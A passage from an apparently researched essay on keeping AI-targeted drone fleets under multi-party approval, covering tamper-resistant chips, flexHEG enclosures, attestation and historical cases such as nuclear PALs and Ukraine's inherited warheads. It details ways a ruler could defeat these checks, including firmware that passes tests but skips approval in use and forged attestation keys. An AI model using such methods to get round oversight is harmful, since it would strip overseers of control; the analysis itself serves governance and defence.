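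Supporters can reply that countries will probably buy the drones anyway. Forethought expects military competition to push armies to automate, and a legislature watching a rival's fleet grow may not wait for a perfect safeguard.

They can also make the rule's limits public. Forethought wants AI companies to have a team try to defeat their protections under realistic conditions. A similar team could try to obtain a drone without the authorization check from the defence ministry's suppliers, then tell the legislature how long it took and whether anybody noticed. If legislators knew the rule would give them about eight months, they would have a reason to keep human soldiers.

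### Replacement under cover of modernisation

A patient ruler doesn't need a secret factory, because drones have to be replaced anyway. If they last five years, a fleet of 20,000 needs 4,000 new ones every year. The ruler can leave the approval step out of the next model, call it an upgrade and have the whole force in twelve months. The factory, the budget and the deliveries are all public, so only the software change has to stay secret. If the chance of discovery is 3% a month, the plan has a 69% chance of staying hidden for those twelve months.

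Gradual change is also harder to resist. Davidson's example on AXRP is Venezuela, which went from a fairly healthy democracy to an authoritarian state over many years, without a clear moment when the coup took place. Opponents of the new drones might likewise struggle to say which delivery to fight.

The best reply is to apply the check at delivery. The approvers' technicians would test each new batch, the legislature would pay only for drones that passed, and the old drones would stay in service until the new ones did. A ruler who wanted an exemption would have to ask for it openly, and the court, the committee and the inspector could object. Waiting would also be risky for the ruler, because an election might give an opponent control of the ungated drones.

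These replies are weaker if the ruler has a loyal majority in the legislature or can classify the new model. They are also weaker in wartime, when drones don't last five years. If the enemy destroyed 2,000 a month, the army would need 4,000 replacements every two months, and few legislators would want to delay deliveries for an inspection.

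## Whether hardware can resist the state that owns it

Testing every new batch of drones doesn't protect the 20,000 already in service, and a ruler in a hurry could try to remove the approval step from those. Software can't stop an engineer who has opened up the drone, but anti-tamper protection might, or at least slow the work down.

How much protection the drones need depends on the engineer's goal. The engineer can steal the weights that all the drones share by successfully attacking one chip, but removing the approval step requires a successful attack on every drone the ruler wants to use. The engineer could also replace the protected chip with an ordinary one, which no casing around the old chip can prevent. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes preventing chip swaps in military drones once a conflict begins as a very difficult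 problem. So the casing helps only if the weapon is key-dependent and the protected chip guards its weights.

### Seals, sensors and self-destruction

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, define the usual terms. A tamper-evident device lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has attacked it, but doesn't stop the attack. A tamper-resistant device costs more to break into than some attackers can afford. A tamper-responding device reacts to an attack, for example by deleting its keys. They call a measure tamper-proof only if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to defeat it, so the same casing can be tamper-proof against a thief but only tamper-resistant against a state.

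A numbered seal over the screws of a drone's casing is tamper-evident. To make the casing tamper-responding, engineers can line it with a mesh of fine wire and add a circuit that constantly measures the mesh's electrical resistance. If a drill cuts the wire, the resistance changes and the circuit erases the keys, which is much quicker than erasing the weights. Petrie and Aarne describe further sensors for temperature, radiation, lasers and sudden changes in voltage. Another method fills the casing with radio waves, whose echoes change if a probe enters. The sensors need a battery because an attacker could otherwise disable them by cutting the power.

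A chip can also work without a stored key. No two casings leave a factory with exactly the same electrical properties, so a chip can measure its own casing each time it starts up and calculate the key from the result. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function. A hole in the casing changes the measurement, and the chip then calculates the wrong key. Petrie and Aarne point out a limit on using this method to disable chips. If all the chips need the same encrypted file, an attacker has to obtain a readable copy only once, and a single disloyal employee of the maker could supply it. This limit applies to the drones because they all need the same weights.

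Codes that people type in need further protection because they're short. Someone who can enter a four-digit code every ten seconds will get through all 10,000 in about 28 hours. If the device locks permanently after five wrong codes, the chance of guessing the right one is 1 in 2,000 with four digits and 1 in 200 billion with twelve.

Erasing the keys leaves a working chip, and the state could load new software onto it. Permanently disabling the chip is meant to prevent this. Petrie and Aarne discuss capacitors that would send a destructive surge through the chip, microscopic links that a high voltage closes permanently, and an experimental layer of reactive material that would burn out the circuits. However, if vibration or cold falsely triggered the mechanism in one drone in 1,000 each month, a fleet of 20,000 would lose about 240 drones a year in peacetime, and commanders would soon ask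 for a less sensitive trigger.

Sealing a chip also traps its heat. That is a serious problem in data centres, where one AI chip can give off 1,200 watts, but a drone's chip gives off far less and is probably easier to enclose. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne knew of only four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. They came from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM device. It was unclear how well the four would resist attacks by a state's laboratories.

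### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States has fitted this kind of protection to its own weapons for more than sixty years. In the 1950s it placed nuclear bombs with allied air forces in Europe, in theory under American control. Members of a congressional committee touring the bases in 1960 found an aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons on a runway in Germany or Turkey (the details are unclear). A foreign pilot sat in the cockpit, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the aircraft tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist with the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

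Permissive action links (PALs) soon followed. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) lists whom they guard against: enemy countries, terrorists, American troops who go rogue or act under pressure, and allies, who were the original motivation. The president isn't on the list, because the lock requires the president's permission. The armed forces resisted PALs for a long time. They accepted them partly because they could spread locked weapons over more bases in a crisis and still control their use.

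The first locks on nuclear weapons were three-digit combination locks. Later ones had four digits, so that two people could each know half of the number, and electrically operated switches followed. Since a thief might wire around a lock on the outside, designers moved it deep inside the weapon, where nobody could reach it without taking the weapon apart. On more recent weapons, they added a protective skin around the lock or the whole weapon, and piercing the skin causes irreparable damage. They also limited the number of wrong codes a person could enter and lengthened the code to six digits and then twelve. The better locks were introduced slowly, and Stein and Feaver (1987), in *Assuring control of nuclear weapons*, reported that about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks in 1981.

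Stein and Feaver also wrote that the newest locks were then believed to stop even somebody with a captured weapon, a set of drawings and the technical ability of a national laboratory from detonating it without the code. If so, by the 1980s designers had already neutralised two of a state's main advantages over a thief, its drawings and its technical ability. Outsiders can't check this because the designs are secret. An admiral was more cautious in 1976, telling Congress only that PALs reduced the probability of an unauthorized detonation.

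The claim assumes an attacker who has a laboratory but no weapons plant. After too many wrong codes, or an attempt to bypass the lock, the weapon has to go back to the plant for reassembly, which makes it useless to a thief. A ruler who owns the plant can have the designers of the protective skin take the weapon apart and rebuild it with a new lock and a code the ruler chooses. The word "permanently" in descriptions of these locks therefore applies only to people without the plant. Rebuilding a weapon might take months, and how many months became a practical question after 1991 for the Soviet missiles Ukraine had inherited.

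The American government seems to have regarded PALs as a way for a state to control its weapons. It offered design details to other nuclear powers for that purpose, and first approached the Soviet Union in 1971.

An owner can unlock a drone more easily than a bomb because a drone's parts are cheap. Nuclear material is so scarce that the state has to recover it from a disabled weapon. With a drone, the ruler's technicians could replace the locked chip for perhaps a few hundred dollars, if they had a readable model to put on the new one.

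### The all-zero code

An owner can also defeat a lock without opening the hardware, by setting a code that everybody knows. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s. In an article that a blog reposted as *CDI.ORG is now owned by a domain squatter* (2013), he wrote that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had quietly set the locks to all zeros. He added that the launch checklist included a step to check that nobody had accidentally dialled in another digit. In his view, the command worried much less about unauthorized launches than about locks interfering with authorized ones. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code.

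The story is often told as if it were about permissive action links (PALs) in general. Metzger (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, shared Blair's article on a cryptography mailing list and summarized it as being about the PALs on many US nuclear weapons. When the story came up on such a list again, Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, corrected it. The zeros concerned coded switches on missiles based in the United States, which were meant to stop launch crews from firing on their own. PALs were originally ordered because of worries about host countries and about enemy troops overrunning a base. The switches weren't meant to restrain senior officers, who had access to the codes anyway. Bellovin wrote that real codes came in after Blair blew the whistle to Congress.

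Bellovin has given two reasons for the military's attitude. Senior generals didn't trust President Kennedy and thought his order showed that he didn't trust them. In an earlier post, Bellovin wrote that the Pentagon was also very worried that a fault in a lock or a procedure would prevent it from using its weapons.

With this correction, the all-zero code is poor evidence about rulers, because no president was trying to escape a check, but it is better evidence about armed forces. If Blair was right, an organisation disabled a check on its own junior staff for years because it feared the check would fail in a war. The commanders of 20,000 drones would have the same fear about a quorum of five busy people. The approvers should therefore generate the keys themselves, and their technicians should regularly test randomly chosen drones in service to see whether they still need those keys.

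### A sealed chip with a supervisor

The nearest equivalent of a modern PAL for AI chips is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues proposed in April 2025. The AI chip and its memory would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, much simpler processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this guarantee processor, which could check it against a set of rules and block anything that broke them. If somebody tried to break into the enclosure, it would wipe its secrets and, in a stricter version, wreck the AI chip.

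Changing the rules might require the agreement of only the chip's owner, or of a quorum of states. Chips might also have to install new firmware about every three months, and the guarantee processor would block any chip that missed the deadline.

In a drone, the guarantee processor could require three of the five approvers to sign each mission, and all five to sign any change to that rule. The ruler's programmers could not then get around the rule without breaking the enclosure. The firmware deadline would give the approvers a second, slower veto, because the whole fleet would lapse if they signed nothing. But three months is a long time to wait after a coup, and a much shorter deadline would give a foreign enemy a reason to attack the approvers.

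Petrie and colleagues have data-centre chips and treaties between states in mind. They are confident that some version is technically feasible, but say that a very high standard of physical security could take several years to reach and that early versions may have to compromise on it. They also accept a form of the omission argument, acknowledging that a state that can make chips could gradually leave an agreement by making them without the guarantee processor.

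Petrie and Aarne sketched a development project costing $10 million to $100 million. It would start with a tamper-evident enclosure, which they hoped would be ready to deploy within one to three years, and leave stronger protection for later. They wrote that states can "likely compromise the best current secure enclosures", though the cost of compromising each device is hard to estimate.

Their answer to this weakness is that an enclosure only has to make breaking the rules more trouble than it's worth for most actors. That is reasonable when the actor is a company tempted to exceed a limit on computing power, but less reassuring when it is a ruler who stands to gain control of a whole country, or who expects to go to prison after losing the next election.

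Commercial hardware offers less protection than this. In 2025, researchers with cheap equipment and physical access defeated the protected enclaves in server processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari put flexHEG, proposed a year earlier, on the third step, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari rated systems in which several parties must cryptographically approve a training run as speculative. Nobody had built one, and it was unclear what should happen if a party didn't respond. Physical inspection was the only verification method Ansari considered ready for use.

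Ansari also argues that it's a mistake to demand a chip that no state can break into. A state with a specialised laboratory can probe or rewire individual chips, but doing this to thousands would be implausibly expensive. The more serious threat is a weakness that the state plants in the design or at the factory, because it would affect every chip in the production run. Ansari therefore recommends combining tamper-evident protection with inspections, similar to how the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material.

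### Opening 2,000 drones

Bypassing the chips in thousands of drones is harder than bypassing one. In a hypothetical case, a ruler has a fleet of 20,000 official drones and wants 2,000 of them to work without approval. The ruler's laboratory can handle 50 drones a day, and half of the attempts destroy the chip. The laboratory then needs 4,000 drones and 80 days. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, it needs the whole fleet and 400 days.

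Seals would make it hard to keep even the faster version secret. After 30 days the laboratory would have opened 1,500 drones, or 7.5% of the fleet. If the approvers' technicians then checked 50 drones at random, they'd have a 98% chance of finding at least one broken seal. This assumes that the ruler can't hide the opened drones from the technicians and that the seals are hard to defeat. Petrie and Aarne mention that some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated.

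Tamper-evident protection can work well against a ruler who fears discovery. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish such attackers from those who spend heavily and don't care who finds out. A ruler planning a coup starts in the first group and moves to the second on the day of the coup, when a broken seal no longer matters. After that, only tamper-responding devices help. Ansari's recommendation is more suitable for a treaty between states, where the other side may have years to react to a broken seal, than for a coup in which the drones are already flying.

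The calculation also assumes that every chip has its own keys. If all the drones shared one secret key, the first success would unlock the other 19,999. The calculation doesn't apply to a ruler who only wants a copy of the weights for new drones and could sacrifice hundreds of chips to get it.

### What the owner has and a thief lacks

Engineering can take away some of the advantages that the state has over a thief.

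| Owner's advantage | What engineering can do | What the owner still has |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time | Make keys expire before a laboratory can extract them | Weights that stay useful for years |
| Many samples | Give each chip different keys | Practice, and one set of weights for the whole fleet |
| The drawings | Publish the design and rely on secret keys | Knowledge of where the sensors are |
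| The makers' staff | Very little | People who can build in a weakness |
| The root keys | Let the approvers generate them jointly | The option of ordering chips with other keys |

Engineering can do most about the root keys and the drawings. If the approvers generate the firmware key together and each chip derives its own key from its casing, the ruler has no master key that the engineers could use on chips already in the fleet. As for the drawings, cryptographers have long designed ciphers on the assumption that the enemy knows everything except the key, and Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be open for anyone to study. Enclosures don't yet meet that standard. Their makers publish little about how they work, probably because the protection depends partly on secrecy, so somebody with the drawings has a head start.

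Time and samples are harder to deny to a state that owns the hardware. Engineers can reduce what the state gains from each successful attack, but they can't stop its laboratories from learning. O'Gara and colleagues note that electron microscopes for imaging chips and ion beams for altering them are becoming cheaper, and that chip makers need similar equipment to find faults in their own products. A drone built to last ten years would therefore have to resist the tools laboratories have in its tenth year.

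The staff who design and build the hardware are the biggest problem. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state that takes part in designing an enclosure could make it vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack. A test at delivery might not reveal such a weakness, or even a much cruder one. They cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in making cars that wrongly passed emissions tests. The cars' software detected the test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during it. A drone's firmware could likewise require three signatures during testing but none when the drone is used in the capital.

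### Inspectors, random samples and foreign parts

To guard against disloyal staff, the approvers need access to the factories. Petrie and colleagues suggest monitoring those that make the important components, and taking some finished components apart to compare them with the published design. The approvers' technicians would have to choose the samples themselves after manufacture, so that nobody could prepare good ones for them.

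If 200 of 20,000 chips had a hidden flaw, destructively inspecting 300 at random would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. But a ruler who only wants the weights needs just one flawed chip, and a sample of 300 would include it only 1.5% of the time. Random sampling can therefore protect the approval rule across the fleet much better than it can protect the weights.

If every chip has the same flaw, any sample will contain it, but the inspectors may not recognise it. O'Gara and colleagues observe that greater chip complexity makes it harder for attackers to find the security features and for defenders to find anything an attacker has hidden. This is another reason to put the approval rule on a small, simple processor of its own. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using chips whose circuits can be configured after manufacture. If the configuration varies, the manufacturer can't know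 in advance which circuits will do the checking, and so can't easily sabotage them.

Using parts from several countries would make the ruler's task even harder. Petrie and Aarne propose fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, giving them the same instructions and following the majority of their outputs. If each manufacturer had an independent 10% chance of secretly working for the ruler, the chance that at least two were doing so would be 2.8%.

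States have accepted foreign hardware on their territory before. According to John's *nuclear arming codes*, the cryptographer Gus Simmons helped make the nuclear test-ban treaties work by designing protocols for sensors that countries placed on each other's soil. The sensors could report only what the treaties allowed, and the protocols made it possible to verify that nobody had tampered with the sensors.

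A host country gains little by breaking such a sensor, because the other side notices when the reports stop or fail their checks. But a ruler who removes the foreign processors from a drone may gain a drone that needs no approval. The ruler's own factory connects those processors to the motors and the warhead, so it could secretly connect a different one instead. The approvers' inspectors would therefore have to examine finished drones as well as chips, and keep doing so after delivery. The substitute processor would still need a readable model, which the ruler would have to steal, train or find elsewhere.

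## When one party held the weapon and another held the codes

Estimates of how long a lock would hold against a state are mostly guesses, because states rarely have to break into weapons that somebody else has locked. The closest case is Ukraine. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had thousands of Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, and Moscow had the launch codes for the missiles. This arrangement lasted four and a half years, until the last warheads left for Russia in June 1996.

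### What Ukraine had and what it lacked

According to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*, Ukraine inherited 1,900 strategic warheads, 44 bombers and 176 intercontinental missiles (130 SS-19s and 46 SS-24s). It also inherited between 2,650 and 4,200 tactical weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield.

Ukraine did more than host the Soviet warheads on its territory. In *The Disintegration of the USSR*, Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues (2025) discuss who guarded the stored warheads. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who worked on the negotiations, heard from retired Russian officers that only Ukrainian personnel had custody. The historian Mariana Budjeryn, who had written that Moscow kept control of the central stores, accepted the correction.

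Launching the missiles still required codes from Moscow. *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (De Andreis and Calogero, 1995) describes a system that required the crew to enter a 12-digit code from the top leadership and locked them out after three failed tries. The system automatically reported any unauthorized attempt to a command post near Moscow, which could deactivate the missiles.

But a Ukrainian factory called Monolith had built many of the locks for Soviet ballistic missiles, although the design office was in St Petersburg. Ukraine had built the SS-24s, but their locks and targeting programs came from Russia. Russia had built the SS-19s, with locks and targeting programs that were largely Ukrainian. Ukraine could therefore maintain the SS-24s, though it knew their locks less well. It knew the locks on the SS-19s but couldn't properly maintain those missiles, partly because they ran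 on a toxic and volatile liquid fuel.

Neither missile was much use against Russia, the country Ukraine had most reason to deter. The SS-24 couldn't hit anything closer than about 2,000 kilometres, and all of Ukraine is closer to Moscow than that. The SS-19 could hit closer targets, but aiming it at a new one probably required satellite measurements that Kyiv didn't have.

The bombers' cruise missiles had simpler locks, and launching them required no code from the national leadership. The bomber crews had also sworn allegiance to Ukraine. But the military had removed the missiles' target and guidance data. The missiles therefore resembled a key-dependent weapon, because Ukraine would have had to recreate missing information rather than cut a wire. De Andreis and Calogero mention that Ukraine could, more crudely, have taken out the warheads and dropped them from aircraft as ordinary bombs.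 A ruler without the model weights could similarly have soldiers fly the drones by radio.

Moscow was least sure of the locks on the tactical weapons. General Evgenii Maslin, who ran the Russian directorate in charge of warheads, wrote that Russia's nuclear forces weren't fully equipped with permissive action links until 1993. Russia wanted the weapons in Ukraine back at once, without waiting to find out how well they were protected. When Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, suspended the transfers in early 1992, Russian officials warned that the remaining weapons might be destroyed where they were. According to Budjeryn, Ukraine's defence ministry, then heavily under Russian influence, resumed the transfers without the civilian leaders' consent. All the tactical weapons were in Russia by May.

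### Six months, ten years or many decades

In 1993, senior Russian officers told TIME that Ukraine was going all out to break the launch codes, especially for the cruise missiles and bombs, and would need six months to a year. Much longer estimates also exist. One is in the National Security Archive's *About Strategic Nuclear Missiles and Other Weapons in Ukraine*, a translated memo of September 1994 by Vitaly Kataev, who headed a business centre for the Russian arms industry. Two more are in a memoir that the head of Russia's negotiating team published in Russia in Global Affairs. They measure different things:

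| Who made the estimate | Task for Ukraine | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Russian officers | Break the codes on the existing weapons | Six months to a year |
| Vitaly Kataev | Build its own missile to fit the existing silos | 10 to 15 years and $2–3 billion |
| Leonid Kuchma, Kravchuk's successor | Start making warheads from beginning to end | At least $160–200 billion within ten years |
| Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister | Become a nuclear power | "Many decades" |

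Only the first of the four estimates is about a lock. All four came from people with something to gain. Russian officers wanted to alarm the West, Kataev and Mikhailov wanted Ukraine to think its position was hopeless, and Kuchma was explaining to his parliament why Ukraine should give up the weapons.

Outsiders also doubted that the locks would hold for long. *A Black Sea spat with doomsday in waiting*, in The Independent, calls it inconceivable that Ukraine, which had built most Soviet missiles, had no engineers who could bypass them. War on the Rocks claims only that Ukrainian know-how would have been enough to establish direct control over parts of the arsenal. In *Break-up of the U.S.S.R*, Blair wrote in 1992 that the designers meant the safeguards to hold for only a finite time and that virtually any of them could eventually be bypassed, even though he thought Soviet safeguards were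 stricter than those of any other nuclear power.

The warheads in Ukraine would have kept aging even if Ukraine had bypassed the codes. Kataev wrote that Soviet warheads lasted about 12 years, because their tritium decays and their plutonium slowly produces americium, whose radioactivity makes a warhead difficult to work on. Those in Ukraine were at least five to eight years old, so they had at most four to seven years left. If Ukraine had started on the codes that autumn and taken a year, it would have had a working arsenal for perhaps three to six years. It had no plant for renewing warheads, and the Arms Control Association's *Inheriting the Bomb* likewise says that they needed continuing maintenance from enterprises in Russia.

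Kataev saw how Russia could use this, and his memo recommends giving Ukraine a list of the warheads with the last date on which Russia could take each one. A note with the memo suggests that Russia stop asking for the warheads, since Ukraine would eventually beg Russia to take them and have to pay. Kataev also wanted to review the supply of spare parts for Ukraine's conventional weapons, which he expected to become unusable within five to ten years without those parts.

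In the negotiations, though, Russia offered maintenance and Ukraine refused it. The Russian negotiator recalls proposing that Russian specialists keep servicing the warheads. The Ukrainians replied with a draft that would have made Russia recognise Ukraine's ownership of them. TIME reported that Ukraine had also stopped letting Russian engineers do routine work on the missiles. This is one side's account of the talks, but Russia's motive is easy to believe, because a neglected warhead next door was dangerous to Russia too. Withholding maintenance is safer for the party doing it when the weapon is a drone, because a neglected drone just stops flying.

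### A truck on the silo

Ukraine wanted to be able to stop Moscow from launching missiles from its territory. Kravchuk asked specialists for a "blocking button", but they couldn't make one, so he and General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army in Ukraine, agreed on a spoken code. Mikhtyuk was not to carry out a launch order from Moscow unless Kravchuk had given him the code.

In effect, a launch needed the agreement of both Moscow and Kyiv. The missiles physically required Moscow's codes, while Kyiv's half of the arrangement depended on Mikhtyuk's loyalty. Pifer says Ukrainian officials seemed confident it would work, and Budjeryn agrees there was no reason to doubt it, but no crisis ever tested it.

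Launch orders could reach the missiles without going through General Mikhtyuk. Blair thought that Kravchuk could cut the communications at Mikhtyuk's headquarters in Vinnitsa, through which orders normally passed, but that Moscow could bypass it in an emergency. The Soviet system also let the top leadership fire land-based missiles directly, without the local crews.

De Andreis and Calogero point out that Ukraine could still have prevented launches by parking a truck on the roof of each silo. It would have needed 176 trucks and some warning. But this veto didn't depend on codes, communications or the missile crews, and Moscow couldn't have removed it by changing the software.

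The approvers of a drone fleet would have no physical control over it if they held only authorization keys. They could gain some by having their own guards lock the drones' hangars. A ruler who had secretly removed the approval step from the firmware would then still have to get past the guards. This safeguard would be crude, and it would stop working once the army dispersed the drones for a war.

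### Why nobody tried the locks

Robin Möser, another contributor to the exchange with Pifer, writes that Ukraine never had operational control of the weapons and never tried to acquire it. Polina Sinovets, who interviewed Kravchuk in 2016, says Kravchuk was apparently interested in exploring a Ukrainian deterrent. If the Russian officers were right that Ukraine was making an all-out effort in 1993, it should have broken the codes by the end of 1994, when it still had most of the strategic warheads. None of these accounts reports that it did. Either the job was harder than the officers thought or, as seems more likely, Ukraine wasn't seriously trying, since Budjeryn found that Ukraine's efforts to create its own nuclear fuel cycle never got past a feasibility study for a uranium enrichment plant.

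Ukraine could also get a good deal by giving up the weapons. Under a January 1994 agreement, Russia would supply reactor fuel in return for the uranium in the warheads, the United States would pay for dismantling the missiles and bombers, and Ukraine would receive security assurances. In March the United States doubled its aid to $700 million, split equally between economic reform and disarmament. Keeping the weapons might have left Ukraine isolated during an economic collapse. In November 1993, parliament had attached conditions to an arms treaty that would have let Ukraine keep more than half of the warheads. Kravchuk said afterward that the country had been on the brink of an economic blockade.

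*Proliferation and Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022) attributes the outcome to ideas about national security, domestic political structures and American leadership, and does not list locks among the causes. Budjeryn also found no widespread fear in Kyiv in the early 1990s that Russia would start a major war. On television, Kravchuk asked his opponents whom they wanted to aim the missiles at. Pifer thinks things could have turned out differently if Ukrainians had seriously expected the invasion that came later.

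This limits what we can learn from Ukraine about a ruler planning a coup. Such a ruler knows where to aim the weapons and may face prison if the plan fails. The locks in Ukraine lasted four and a half years, but the government had little wish to break them. The only estimate of how long a determined attempt would take is the officers' six months to a year.

### Thor missiles and the Cyprus crisis

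From 1959 to 1963 the Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles in eastern England. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Acting alone, the British could at best have fired a missile that wouldn't explode. The Americans needed the British too, because British crews ran the launch sites. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 the crews made nearly all the missiles ready to fire, but neither government tried to use them without the other.

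The American officer was on a British base, surrounded by British servicemen who could have taken the launch key by force. The alliance was the key's main protection. Britain relied on the United States for nuclear technology and would have lost much more than it gained by seizing the key.

American nuclear weapons in Greece and Turkey had even less protection in July 1974, when Greece's military government backed a coup in Cyprus and Turkey invaded the island. Both countries were NATO members with aircraft that could carry American nuclear bombs, which American troops guarded. During the crisis, the US defense secretary, James Schlesinger, learned that many tactical weapons had no permissive action links and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of them. The Americans reportedly moved the bombs from aircraft on alert into storage. It took two more years to finish fitting the locks.

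The 1974 crisis shows why Schlesinger wanted locks. A few guards can't hold off an army for long, but a lock might have kept seized weapons useless long enough for American reinforcements to arrive or diplomats to settle the matter. Blair similarly describes Soviet locks as effective only if the military regains control fairly quickly. Nobody seized a bomb in 1974, so the crisis doesn't show whether a lock would have stopped a Greek or Turkish laboratory.

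### Aircraft that need their seller

The 2025 dispute over exported F-35 fighters was about supply rather than codes. The Pentagon denied that the jets had a kill switch. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, replied that Denmark couldn't simply take its word, and that the United States could ground the jets anyway by withholding spare parts.

The buyers get these parts from a shared international stock that the American-led programme manages. They also need software updates and mission data files, which help the aircraft recognise enemy radars. Without new files an F-35 would still fly, but it might fail to identify a radar introduced or modified since the last update. A drone's targeting model would similarly go out of date if the body in charge of retraining withheld new weights.

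Israel negotiated more independence for its F-35s than other buyers did, including the right to install some of its own systems and do major maintenance at home. No one knows how long the other buyers' jets would remain useful without American help, because the United States hasn't cut off an F-35 operator.

The United States embargoed parts for the 79 F-14 fighters Iran had bought before its 1979 revolution. Iran took parts from some aircraft to repair others, made some parts itself and smuggled in more. The embargo greatly reduced the number of F-14s that could fly, but Iran still used them throughout its eight-year war with Iraq, and a few were in service four decades after the embargo began.

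A ruler with 20,000 drones would cope with a parts cutoff more easily than Iran did. If a coup needs 2,000 working drones, the other 18,000 can be stripped for parts. The ruler also needs them for days or weeks, not for an eight-year war. Withholding parts would therefore do very little during a coup, though it could gradually weaken a fleet that the ruler relied on to stay in power.

### Powers that a court lacks

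Codes mattered most for the long-range missiles in Ukraine, because they prevented immediate use while the governments negotiated. The American key did the same for the Thor missiles, although it would have been easy to steal. In 1974 the problem was the lack of locks. Supply and upkeep are the main source of control over the F-35, and in Ukraine they would have become decisive once the warheads began to expire. But Ukraine gave up its weapons for political reasons before that happened. Politics also kept the British from taking the American officer's key.

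In each of these cases, the party without the weapon was a foreign state with power of its own. Russia had an army, a nuclear arsenal and most of the oil and nuclear fuel that Ukraine depended on. The United States could offer money and threaten isolation. Both were prepared to destroy weapons they couldn't control. Russia's 1992 warning about the tactical weapons had a precedent in the Cuban missile crisis, when the American commander in Turkey had orders to destroy the Jupiter missiles there rather than let anyone launch them without President Kennedy's permission.

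A court or a legislative committee can't invade, impose an embargo or bomb a hangar, and it normally relies on the executive's police to enforce its decisions. Even if bypassing its key takes six months, it may have no forces to send in that time.

Codes held by a domestic court are also easier to seize. A ruler can arrest a judge in the same city and search the court's safe, whereas Kyiv couldn't arrest the generals in Moscow who had the launch codes. Splitting the key among five approvers makes this harder. Keeping some of their shares in an allied country would too, but it would limit the country's sovereignty as much as requiring a foreign signature on the firmware.

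## Approval for weapons that are out of contact

Approvers who keep their key shares abroad, or in five different cities, can use them only with a two-way communication link to the drones. Before approving a mission, they want evidence that the drones still run the software they agreed to, and their approval then has to reach the drones. An enemy will try to cut that link in a war, and a ruler may cut it in a coup.

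### How a drone reports on itself

Attestation, the signed report from a device on what software it is running, lets the approvers check a drone they can't see. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, describe the general method for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. On a drone it would work roughly like this:

1. The drone starts up in the same order as in secure boot, but each program also hashes the next one before starting it, up to the targeting software and the AI model.
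2. The approvers' computer sends the drone a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip signs its record of the hashes together with the random number, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
4. The approvers' computer checks the signature and the random number, then compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

Altered firmware must not be able to erase its own hash from the record. The chip therefore keeps a single value R and updates it with each new measurement m:

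R(new) = H(R(old), m)

H is a hash function, which nobody knows how to run backwards, so a program that starts late can add to the record but can't restore an earlier value. The random number stops the ministry from recording a good report on Monday and sending it again on Friday after changing the software.

If everything matches, the approvers can send the key to the drone's weights. Birkholz and colleagues list a commercial version in which a manufacturer releases the key to a machine-learning model only to devices that pass the check.

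### What the report proves

A genuine report proves that a particular chip loaded particular software when it last started, and that it signed the report after the challenge went out. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device can change immediately afterwards. While they have a link, the approvers can reduce this risk by requesting a new report every few minutes. However, somebody who exploits a flaw in the running software may not need to change the start-up hashes.

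A matching hash doesn't rule out a back door that the approvers missed, and reports from the official fleet don't cover ungated drones in a warehouse.

The approvers also have to assume that whoever vouches for the chips' signing keys is honest, which is the most serious weakness when the ruler owns the root of trust. Suppose the ministry's chip plant certifies a signing key for each of 20,000 drones, then certifies one more and loads it into an ordinary computer. That computer can answer any challenge with the approved hashes and a valid signature. The approvers would then send the weights key to the ministry, thinking they were sending it to a drone. The ministry has to do this only once because all the drones share the same weights.

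*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, also notes that nothing in the design of protected hardware in general prevents a spy agency and a manufacturer from producing valid reports together. They couldn't necessarily read the secrets of a genuine device that was already running, but they could add a fake device to the network, which is all the ministry needs. *CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (2026) replaces a central certificate authority with attestation, but acknowledges that this only moves the trust to the hardware manufacturer.

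The approvers can make the fraud harder by keeping their own list of drones. Their technicians would watch each chip generate its key at the factory and record the matching public key, and the approvers would ignore any key not on the list. The ruler would then have to get a fake chip registered or extract a key from a real one, as researchers did with server processors in 2025.

### Jamming as a veto

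If a drone needs approval at the moment of attack, an enemy with a jammer can block that approval. Jamming means transmitting radio signals that drown out or confuse the ones a drone needs from its operator or from navigation satellites.

Ukraine has become the main test of approval for weapons that are out of contact. Good figures for the share of drones lost to jamming are hard to find, but soldiers have described what jamming does to them. An officer with the call sign Secret told Laichter and Moroziuk (*Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, 2026) that some Russian drones fly on when his unit jams them, while others turn back to where they last had a stable signal. If the unit then stops jamming, the drone comes forward again, and by repeating this the unit can keep it circling until it runs out of fuel. For a time the unit also sent a false command to reconnect, which made drones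 disconnect from their real operator and fall.

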